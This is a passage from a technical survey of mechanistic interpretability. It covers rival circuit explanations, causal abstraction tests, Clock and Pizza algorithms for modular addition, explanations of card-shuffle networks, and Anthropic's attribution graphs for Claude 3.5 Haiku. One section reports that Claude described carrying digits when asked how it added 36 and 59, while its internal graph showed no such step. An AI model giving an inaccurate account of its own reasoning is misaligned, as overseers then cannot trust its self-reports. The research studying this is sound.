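Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks from a family of interchangeable sub-networks. Their result is more convincing because they checked that their tests could detect a real difference, using small networks trained to follow two separate rules. But the result doesn't hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when they extract and test circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

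The overlap objection is also weaker when the rival groups have no units in common. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions. In one about *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba to reach the answer, Scar. Yavuz chose 12 units and overwrote their activations with ones from a simpler question whose answer was Simba. In most cases the model then ranked Simba above Scar, or made the equivalent mistake on another question. Overwriting 12 random units never had this effect.

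Twelve units have 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was low, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was high. Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence needs a fresh test.

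These experiments show that large models have redundant parts, as some of the exclusive-or placements did, but not that the models have thousands of incompatible algorithms. If two groups of units both push a model towards the output "Simba", an explanation that includes only one group is incomplete but may still describe that group correctly.

The toy results also don't settle what happens in large models. Larger networks had more explanations and networks with more tasks had fewer, so the two trends point in opposite directions for a language model, which is larger and performs far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but think that anyone who believes so should show why. How consistent and specific an explanation is also depends on its level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components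 were much the same across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single units were specific to a task but varied between examples of it.

### Living with several explanations

Méloux and colleagues discuss three ways to respond. One is to accept several explanations as long as they are useful for predicting or controlling the network. Someone who wants to know which units to change to get a certain output can use either of two perfect placements. They compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

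Another response is to demand more of each explanation, and the third is to combine several criteria.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that the obvious criterion, preferring the smallest sub-network, is sufficient. They ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit. In their experiments, neither sparsity nor simplicity was enough to identify a single explanation.

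*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a very small network. (The title refers to brain researchers who scanned a dead salmon and, using standard statistics, found activity that seemed to respond to human emotions.) Two units each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. The network still gives the right answers if either one of the units is deleted, so there are two smallest sub-networks that give the right answers. They are mirror images, so any preference that treats the two units alike must rate both sub-networks equally.

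Intervening on the network is a better test. When the input is 0, setting one copy to 1 makes the output 1, but an explanation that mentions only the other copy predicts 0. The only explanation that passes such tests includes both units, so neither of the smallest sub-networks correctly explains how the network works. Adding tests can only rule out explanations, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which tests will distinguish between competing ones.

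### Stricter tests, and maps that can match anything

A stricter test would draw on causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be translated into the algorithm's so that changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange accuracy checks only part of this. A full causal abstraction would also have to account for all the network's states and justify leaving out any component. These requirements would rule out an account of the four-unit example that ignored what x does to p and q.

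How many explanations fit a network depends on what counts as a translation. Networks often spread a piece of information over many units, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible formula that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They transplant one of these numbers, then convert the set back into activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which take weighted sums of activations.

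Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, under fairly mild conditions. The most important are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for any given output, each layer has a pattern of activations that produces it. A flexible enough map can then carry out the algorithm itself, as a look-up table. It identifies the two inputs from their activations, looks up the algorithm's answer after the transplant, and supplies activations that make the network give that answer.

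This also happens in practice. In one task from Sutter and colleagues, language models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. With a flexible map, models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, although an untrained model can't do the task at all. Such a map failed when tested on names that weren't in its training data. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check, but Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how flexible a map may be. They advise using linear maps only when there is reason to think that the network stores the information linearly.

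There is some reason to think so for language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a trained large language model that stores a step of an algorithm in a non-linear form, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a carry-the-one step in how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and adding 18 + 11 does not, so transplanting "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The simplest linear maps, which only rotate the activations, could not do this reliably, but a slightly more flexible one could.

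The team then deleted the part of the activations that this map used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The supposed carry step apparently wasn't necessary for addition. The map had linked a pattern that differs between sums with and without a carry to an unrelated pattern that shifts the answer by ten. This isn't quite proof, because the model might have compensated for the deletion, but it shows why a high interchange accuracy needs a second test, such as deletion.

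In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) give conditions under which explanations do stay fixed. They consider networks in which each concept occupies its own block of numbers, and prove that rewriting the numbers within a block, or moving them to new positions, preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Any other reversible change breaks at least one of these abstractions. For example, suppose two concepts are stored as the bits u and v, and someone replaces u with the exclusive-or of u and v. Setting the first concept to 0 now means copying v into the new bit, so the two concepts no longer occupy separate blocks.

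This describes exactly which changes make no difference for blocks of activations, roughly as Kalman did for linear systems. It applies only once someone has found the right blocks. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) addresses an earlier step and gives conditions under which the network, not the search method, determines the list of features. The demanding condition is that each feature, after one more layer of processing, can still be expressed using only the features on that list.

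### A list of virtues

To combine criteria, researchers need to know which ones to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, drew up a list from the philosophy of science. An explanation of a network must be open to refutation and must describe a chain of causes inside the network. Among those that qualify, they prefer explanations with certain virtues, including:

- Accuracy: the explanation makes the observed data probable.
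- Fruitfulness: it also makes new data probable.
- Simplicity: it has few parts, a short description, or a short program that could generate it.
- Unification: it connects observations that would otherwise seem separate.
- Lawfulness: it relies on general principles about neural networks.
- Being hard to vary: no small change to it would give a better balance of accuracy and complexity.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. The three measures of simplicity can give conflicting results, as different measures did for the electrical circuits.

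Accuracy can't separate the twelve placements in the second exclusive-or network, because all twelve have perfect scores. Fruitfulness is hard to judge when a network has only four possible inputs. Being hard to vary is a more useful test. It rules out the longer formulas, because their idle step can be cut without making them less accurate. That leaves only "at least one, and not both" and a reworded version of it. The first formula has two placements, which differ in which of two units detects that at least one input is 1, and none of the virtues gives a reason to prefer either unit.

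But both units affect the output, since the interchange test succeeds with either of them. The short formula assigns a role to only one, so a preference for simplicity discards the longer formulas, which are the only accounts that include both working units. The same thing happened with the two copies of an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that accuracy should cover interventions on both units at once as well as on one at a time. The short formula might then lose its perfect score, but that would be due to the extra experiments rather than the preference for simplicity.

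## Networks that learned arithmetic: rival accounts of the same weights

The rival explanations of the exclusive-or network came from a computer search, and nobody had argued for any of them. But researchers have seriously disagreed about how to explain slightly larger networks that learned to add numbers or combine shuffles of cards.

### Addition on a clock face

Adding modulo n means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by n. People do this with n = 12 when they work out that six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. One method is to turn the numbers into angles. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30°, so 8 is 240° and 6 is 180°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

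Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a version of this method in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and only after about 10,000 passes through the data did it get nearly all the others right. By their account, the trained network works like this:

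1. It turns a and b into points on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa), sin(wa) and cos(wb), sin(wb). Here w is a whole multiple of 360°/113.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) and picks the highest.

The right answer scores 1 because its angle is a whole number of turns. For 8 + 6 on the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1.

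With 113 numbers on the circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles with different values of w, called frequencies. On the 12-hour clock, a second circle with w = 150° would give 1 and 3 a score of −0.87, cancelling their 0.87 from the first. The right answer would then total 2, and the best wrong answer 1.

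Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while removing any other frequency did not worsen them. Keeping only the five reduced the loss, a measure of error, by 70%. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores.

This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles, but weaker evidence about step 2, since any other way of combining points on the circles would also fail if the circles were removed. Weighted sums of the units' activations did closely match the cosine and sine of w(a + b), but a rival method would produce similar patterns.

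### Taking the midpoint

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that rival mechanism in networks trained to add modulo 59. Step 2 requires multiplication. A transformer can multiply with attention, which combines information from different inputs, because the weight it gives each input depends on the inputs themselves. In some networks, Zhong and colleagues fixed these attention weights, so the networks could only add the two points before passing the sum to ordinary units. These networks still learned the task.

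Half the sum of two points is their midpoint, and its coordinates are

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)

So the midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) times the point on the circle at angle w(a + b)/2. Its angle depends on the sum, which the network has to compute, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference. The midpoint is near the edge when the two points are close together, and at the centre, where it has no direction, when they are opposite.

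The angle is only half the one required, which causes an ambiguity. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both make 4, but the first midpoint is at 60° and the second at 240°. Both are on the same line through the centre, and doubling the angles makes them equal, since 480° is the same direction as 120°. Ordinary units can double an angle t approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Each answer ends up with two facing slices of the disc, so Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza and the earlier one the Clock. The Pizza's score for c is

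|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor gives a way to tell the two algorithms apart. Here is the score of the correct answer for four ways of making 4 on the 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs with the same difference, as a share of its variation over all pairs. This share should be low for a Pizza network, because the difference largely determines the score. It was 0.17 for a typical network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with normal attention. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

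Even the wrong formula may reach a figure like 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same problem with artificial data, where patterns suited to the Clock explained 81% of the variance in scores made to follow the Pizza, and the reverse was also true. A good overall fit is therefore poor evidence for either algorithm, and the test on differences is much more informative.

Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the strength of attention increased. But only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which neither algorithm describes.

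### One kind of unit, two kinds of score

So far this resembles the lobsters, whose circuits differ from animal to animal. Zhong and colleagues did not dispute Nanda's account of Nanda's own network. The dispute over the same weights began when Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong's team had published. In both networks, for each frequency they examined, the two coordinates of the sum of the two points accounted for more than 99% of the variation in what the units received. This sum was supposed to be the hallmark of the Pizza. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

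They also found that neither of Zhong's two numerical tests always separates networks with normal attention from those with fixed attention. This does limited damage to Zhong and colleagues' account, because they had not claimed that a network's design determines its algorithm, and had themselves trained a very wide network with normal attention that turned out to be a Pizza. The downloaded Clock is harder to explain, because it is unclear why its score depends so little on the difference between the points if it starts by adding them.

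The answer probably lies in how the units divide up the work. In McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the basic model of a unit has the input

cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q)

where p and q are fixed angles that differ from unit to unit. If the input is positive, the unit adds to the score of each c in proportion to cos(wc + p + q). By the same identity as for the midpoint, the input equals

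2 cos((w(a − b) + p − q)/2) × cos((w(a + b) + p + q)/2)

Suppose p and q are equal within each unit, and their shared value is spread evenly around the circle across units. The first factor is then cos(w(a − b)/2) in every unit, and adding up many units gives the Pizza's score.

If p and q are unrelated, any given difference makes the first factor large in some units and small in others, and these variations average out over many units. The total is then proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score, even though no unit multiplies anything. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the probability of a correct answer from a network of this second kind approaches 1 as the number of units grows.

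Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' measurements fit this well. The most Clock-like results on Zhong's tests came from networks with no attention, which received the two points side by side and could give them unrelated angles. In transformers with normal attention, p and q were usually close, though less close than in the networks that add the points, and some units had a term that depended directly on a + b. That could reduce the dependence on the difference, but nobody has shown that it fully accounts for the downloaded Clock.

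So a Clock-like score on the difference test doesn't prove that a network multiplies sines and cosines, which is the Clock's second step. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports scores between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks that add modulo 31, well above the 0.85 of Zhong's Clock. Those scores are unlike the Pizza's, but they don't show that the networks do this multiplication.

### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

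A similar dispute arose over group multiplication. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. The turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains that when order makes no difference, a finite group is equivalent to one or more modular additions side by side. Order matters for shuffles, and a network trained on them receives two shuffles and learns to output the single shuffle with the same effect.

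Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks by matrix representations. A representation assigns each operation a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two tables gives the table for the combined operation. On their account the network:

1. looks up the tables for the two shuffles;
2. multiplies them;
3. multiplies the result by the table that undoes c, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal to get the score of c.

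If c is right, undoing it completely cancels the combination of a and b, and the total is as high as possible. For the clock, this gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda's algorithm is a special case. For five cards, one representation scores each answer as the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus one. The right shuffle gets 4, and one that swaps two cards gets 2.

Chughtai and colleagues could explain 84.8% of the variance in one network's scores with this representation and a simpler one, which records only whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps. The network's predictions improved when the researchers discarded the rest of the variation in the scores.

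In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained the same kind of network using cosets. Cosets are built from a smaller group inside the large one, such as the 24 shuffles that leave the top card in place. Following each of these 24 with the same fixed shuffle gives another set of 24, which all send the top card to the same position. The 120 shuffles therefore fall into five cosets of 24, one for each position the top card can end up in.

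Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) summarise the coset account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. In this account, each shuffle's contribution to a unit depends only on that shuffle's coset. The two contributions cancel when the combined shuffle has a certain property, such as sending the second card to the fourth place. Otherwise, the unit can become active, which favours answers without that property. The account therefore describes a process of elimination and involves no matrix multiplication.

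### Filling the gaps in both accounts

Wu and colleagues found that the individual units in all the networks they examined fitted both teams' descriptions. But neither team had explained how the units together produce the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how units that can only add numbers and replace negative totals with 0 multiply tables. The coset account specified when two contributions should cancel, but many choices of weights produce that cancellation, including bad ones that also make contributions nearly cancel when they shouldn't.

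The unified account says which weights the network uses. For the representation that counts cards, it needs at least 25 units, one for each pair of a starting place i and a finishing place j. It comes down to this:

1. Each of the five places has a fixed number.
2. The unit for i and j finds the place from which the second shuffle brings a card to j, and takes that place's number. It subtracts the number of the place to which the first shuffle sends the card from i.
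3. If the result is positive, the unit counts against every answer that moves a card from i to j.

For the right answer, the two places in step 2 are always the same, so it gets no penalties. For a wrong answer, some of the five differences aren't zero, as long as the five numbers are distinct. These differences add up to zero because both sets of places include every place once, so at least one difference is positive and the answer gets a penalty.

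In an example with three cards, places 1, 2 and 3 have the numbers 0, 1 and 3. The first shuffle moves the cards in places 1, 2 and 3 to places 2, 3 and 1, and the second swaps the cards in places 1 and 2. The right answer for the two shuffles together is that the cards in places 2 and 3 swap, and it gets no penalty. A wrong answer is that every card stays put, which means the card that started in place 3 also ends there. The second shuffle doesn't move the card in place 3, so this card would have to be in place 3 (number 3) after the first shuffle. But the first shuffle moved it to place 1 (number 0). The two numbers differ by 3, so the penalty is 3.

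The account also explains why networks in the earlier work learned one representation of five-card shuffles much more often than another, although both use four-by-four tables. Wu and colleagues showed that the more common one needs at least 25 units and the other at least 100.

### A shorter proof as a test of an explanation

To judge the explanations, Wu and colleagues asked how much each one helps to prove about the network. Anyone can find a network's exact accuracy on five-card shuffles by trying all 14,400 pairs. If an explanation is any good, it should allow a quicker proof that the accuracy is at least some percentage. The procedure has four steps:

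1. Build an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find how far its score for the right answer exceeds its best wrong score.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could shrink that lead.
4. Count the pairs where the lead is larger than this. The real network must be right on all of them.

In the unified account the lead is the same for every pair of shuffles, so running the ideal network once is enough for step 2. These are the averages for 100 trained networks:

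| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% figure combines guarantees of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

Explanations do better on this test when they cover the whole network and specify it precisely. The test is also hard to cheat, since a wrong explanation can give a weak guarantee but never a false one. Wu and colleagues examined networks with no guarantee and found that some used different numbers for the same place in different units, while others lacked some necessary units. The 55 networks without either fault had an average guarantee of 91.7%.

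Interventions on the network had been less revealing. Stander's team had used them to support the coset account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that the coset account could not possibly fit. (Interchange interventions on the exclusive-or network had likewise supported two algorithms at once.)

A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, which was right about the units in every network, though the test did not measure that. The guarantee also depends on how the informal explanation is turned into a proof procedure, and a cleverer procedure might have produced a guarantee above 0% from cosets. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which tried the method earlier on networks that pick the largest of several numbers, identifies another obstacle. A real network differs from the ideal one by many small errors with no pattern.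 A proof has to allow for the worst case at each step, so the allowances add up even if the actual errors mostly cancel out.

The test also doesn't always show which explanation is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, since a tighter guarantee usually takes a longer proof. One explanation may give the tighter guarantee and another the shorter proof. Two explanations that describe the same regularity in different words could also lead to the same proof, so its length would give no reason to prefer either.

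### A common algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues went further and argued that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks all carry out one abstract algorithm. They compared it to a standard graph search, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the items waiting to be searched in a linked list or a queue.

Their model is the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits one modular addition into smaller ones. Suppose the problem is to add 9 and 10 on a 12-hour clock. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 7, so that is the answer. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is where the two cosets overlap.

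This can't work exactly for 59 or 113, because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. Each frequency leaves a different set of likely answers, and a handful of frequencies together single out the right one. They proved that the number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of n, and the number their networks learned grew the same way. When n was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn the frequencies that give exact cosets.

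They also replaced units in trained networks with idealised waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training conditions. The shape of the waves may not matter much. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three designs, built from square waves, cosine waves or a mixture, all reach perfect accuracy as the number of units grows.

The common algorithm is a real discovery about what these networks share, but it leaves out details that matter for some predictions. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network failed completely at certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. In both networks each frequency narrows down the answers, but knowing this is not enough to predict either result. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires the lower-level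 account.

The two disputes ended differently. The matrix and coset accounts were compatible, since each described something true of the same units, and the mistake was to treat either as the whole mechanism. The Clock and the Pizza are incompatible as formulas for one network's scores, because only the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between the inputs. As accounts of how units work, they look more like two ends of a range, with matching angles at one end and unrelated angles at the other.

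The claim that all such networks share an algorithm is still open. McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to other groups, and they did not test the many groups between modular addition and shuffles. The claim would also have to cover the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles. Even for five-card shuffles, Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of the networks they trained.

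## Large language models: explanations built from a substitute model

A large language model uses the same billions of weights to write, translate, add and answer questions, whereas a network trained only on addition or card shuffles does one task. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained parts of one such model by building a more readable network that imitates it and working out how the imitation reaches its answers. Wiener's white boxes also imitated a system, without revealing its parts.

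### Why reading the weights is not enough

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares someone who has a network's weights to a physicist who can measure and move every atom but still doesn't know how the weather works. The quantities that matter in a network's computation, called features, are generally not single units or weights, so researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited particles they couldn't see.

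Single units are hard to read because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Suppose part of a model has room for only two numbers but has to keep track of three things about a text:

| Concept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
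| French | 1 | 0 |
| Legal | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

All three concepts affect the first number, so it has no simple meaning, but someone who knows the table can still decode the pair. They score each concept by multiplying the pair's first number by the concept's first number, doing the same with the second numbers, and adding the results. For a French text, the pair is (1, 0), and the scores are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. Replacing the negative scores with 0 leaves only French.

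A French legal text gives the sum of the French and legal rows, (0.5, 0.87). Because the three rows add up to zero, French at strength 2, legal at strength 2 and poetry at strength 1 give the same pair, as do infinitely many other mixtures. Someone who expects few concepts to be active at once will choose French and legal at strength 1, but the two numbers alone don't justify that choice.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

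In a real model nobody knows the table beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to learn it:

1. Run the language model on a lot of text and record the activations at one place in it. Call each list of activations h.
2. Convert h into a much longer list of feature strengths, z = f(Wh + b). W and b are adjustable numbers, and f sets most of the strengths to 0.
3. Rebuild the activations from the features, as ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature, like a row of the table above.
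4. Adjust all these numbers to make the squared difference between h and ĥ small while keeping few features active. Some versions penalise active features, and others simply keep the k strongest.
5. Look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "percent signs" or "adverbs of frequency".

An autoencoder describes a model's state at one place but not how the model gets from one state to the next. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer of ordinary units from that layer's input, again using features that are mostly inactive, so researchers can put it in the layer's place.

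*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them are active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

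### Drawing a graph of causes

To explain the model's answer to a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues go through these steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, which determine how information moves between tokens. Keep them fixed from then on.
2. Replace the ordinary units with the transcoder's features.
3. At each layer, add whatever the features failed to reproduce. These corrections are called error nodes, and nobody can interpret them.
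4. Work out how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is the earlier feature's strength times a weight, so a feature of strength 3 with a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
5. Remove the features that hardly affect the answer. This usually cuts their number by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
6. Group features that play similar roles, by hand.

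The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features led to other features and to the answer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws such graphs for other companies' downloadable models.

Step 3 makes the substitute's output exactly the same as the original's on that prompt. The same correction would produce a match with any set of features, however badly chosen, so the match is not evidence that the graph is correct.

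### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give the graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". It has two main paths:

- Size: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- Last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

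The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. The size path can be imprecise because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so any estimate within 4 of the true sum is good enough.

The model needs something like the feature for the pair of endings, because a single feature computed directly from the two numbers could not detect every sum equal to 5 without also responding to other sums. Suppose the feature's input is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, and it is active if the total is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, those two totals add up to something positive. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four amounts, so their totals add up to the same thing and at least one of them must be positive. The feature would therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

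The researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of a group of features in the original model and looking at what changed. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, which is what the model would get if it took both numbers to end in 9. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such figures.

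The feature for endings 6 and 9 was also active in text that isn't obviously about arithmetic, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Nobody had built the explanation of "36+59" to fit journal citations, so this result supports it much more strongly than another sum would have.

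### The model's own explanation

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone, and no step for carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training on sums shapes the features that produce a model's answers, and that the model separately learns to explain addition from examples of how people usually explain it. The model's description of its own method is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing like any other.

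Some of the interventions don't distinguish the hypothesis that the model carries from the mechanism in the graph. If the model carries and an intervention makes it read 36 as 39, it will answer 98, as the graph also predicts. The feature for sums near 92 stayed active when the last-digit path failed, which is better evidence for the graph. A model that carries gets its tens digit partly from the last digits and doesn't need a rough estimate of the sum.

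A sharper test would replace the pair 6 and 9 with 1 and 2, which add up to 3 with nothing to carry. If the model carries, its answer should be 83, because the tens digit is then 3 + 5 = 8. The two-path account predicts 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92.

Two other teams reached related conclusions by different methods. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied the units of language models directly and found a collection of rules of thumb about size and last digits. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found numbers arranged on circles, as in the clock-face algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues' features are broadly consistent with both findings, although some, such as one for sums that begin with 95, don't fit the circle description.

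### How far the substitute matches the original

Without the error nodes, the substitute matches the original model much less closely. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model, and the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They had left out prompts that were easy for the original, so the figure would be higher for ordinary text. The test did not cover Haiku, whose activations the features reproduce less accurately.

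Ameisen and colleagues warn that a substitute could reproduce all the original's activations on its training text and still use a different mechanism, which would show up only on unfamiliar inputs. This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, under which an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Anthropic's substitute meets that standard perfectly on any one prompt, whatever its features are, because its error nodes correct any mismatch.

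A stricter test is to make the same change in both models and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, so a graph is more trustworthy for a short step than for a long chain.

The choice of substitute also affects the graph. In one example, researchers explained how the 18-layer model completes the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph included a chain of seven Copenhagen features, as well as features for Copenhagen and Denmark that strengthened each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated steps, which made the graph easier to read. But if the original model contains that mutual strengthening, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

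The best evidence for these graphs comes from interventions on the original model. In one example, the model was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the graph, it first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct route. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

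Some successful interventions are stronger evidence than others. Lindsey and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. Their method also holds some activations fixed, which guarantees that certain effects inside the model will agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

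The graphs leave out some computations. When Haiku is asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three lettered options, it picks B, for 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified B as correct, because that information moves through attention, which the method holds fixed. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

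### Do the same features come back?

If features are real parts of a model, two autoencoders trained on that model should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only their random initial weights.

They then paired up the features so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once by comparing the numbers that detect each feature and once by comparing the numbers that rebuild the activations from it. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45° or less) each time. In a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B.

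More runs did not solve the problem. With nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these features had clear meanings, such as one that detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up a model's activations but does not list the features the model uses.

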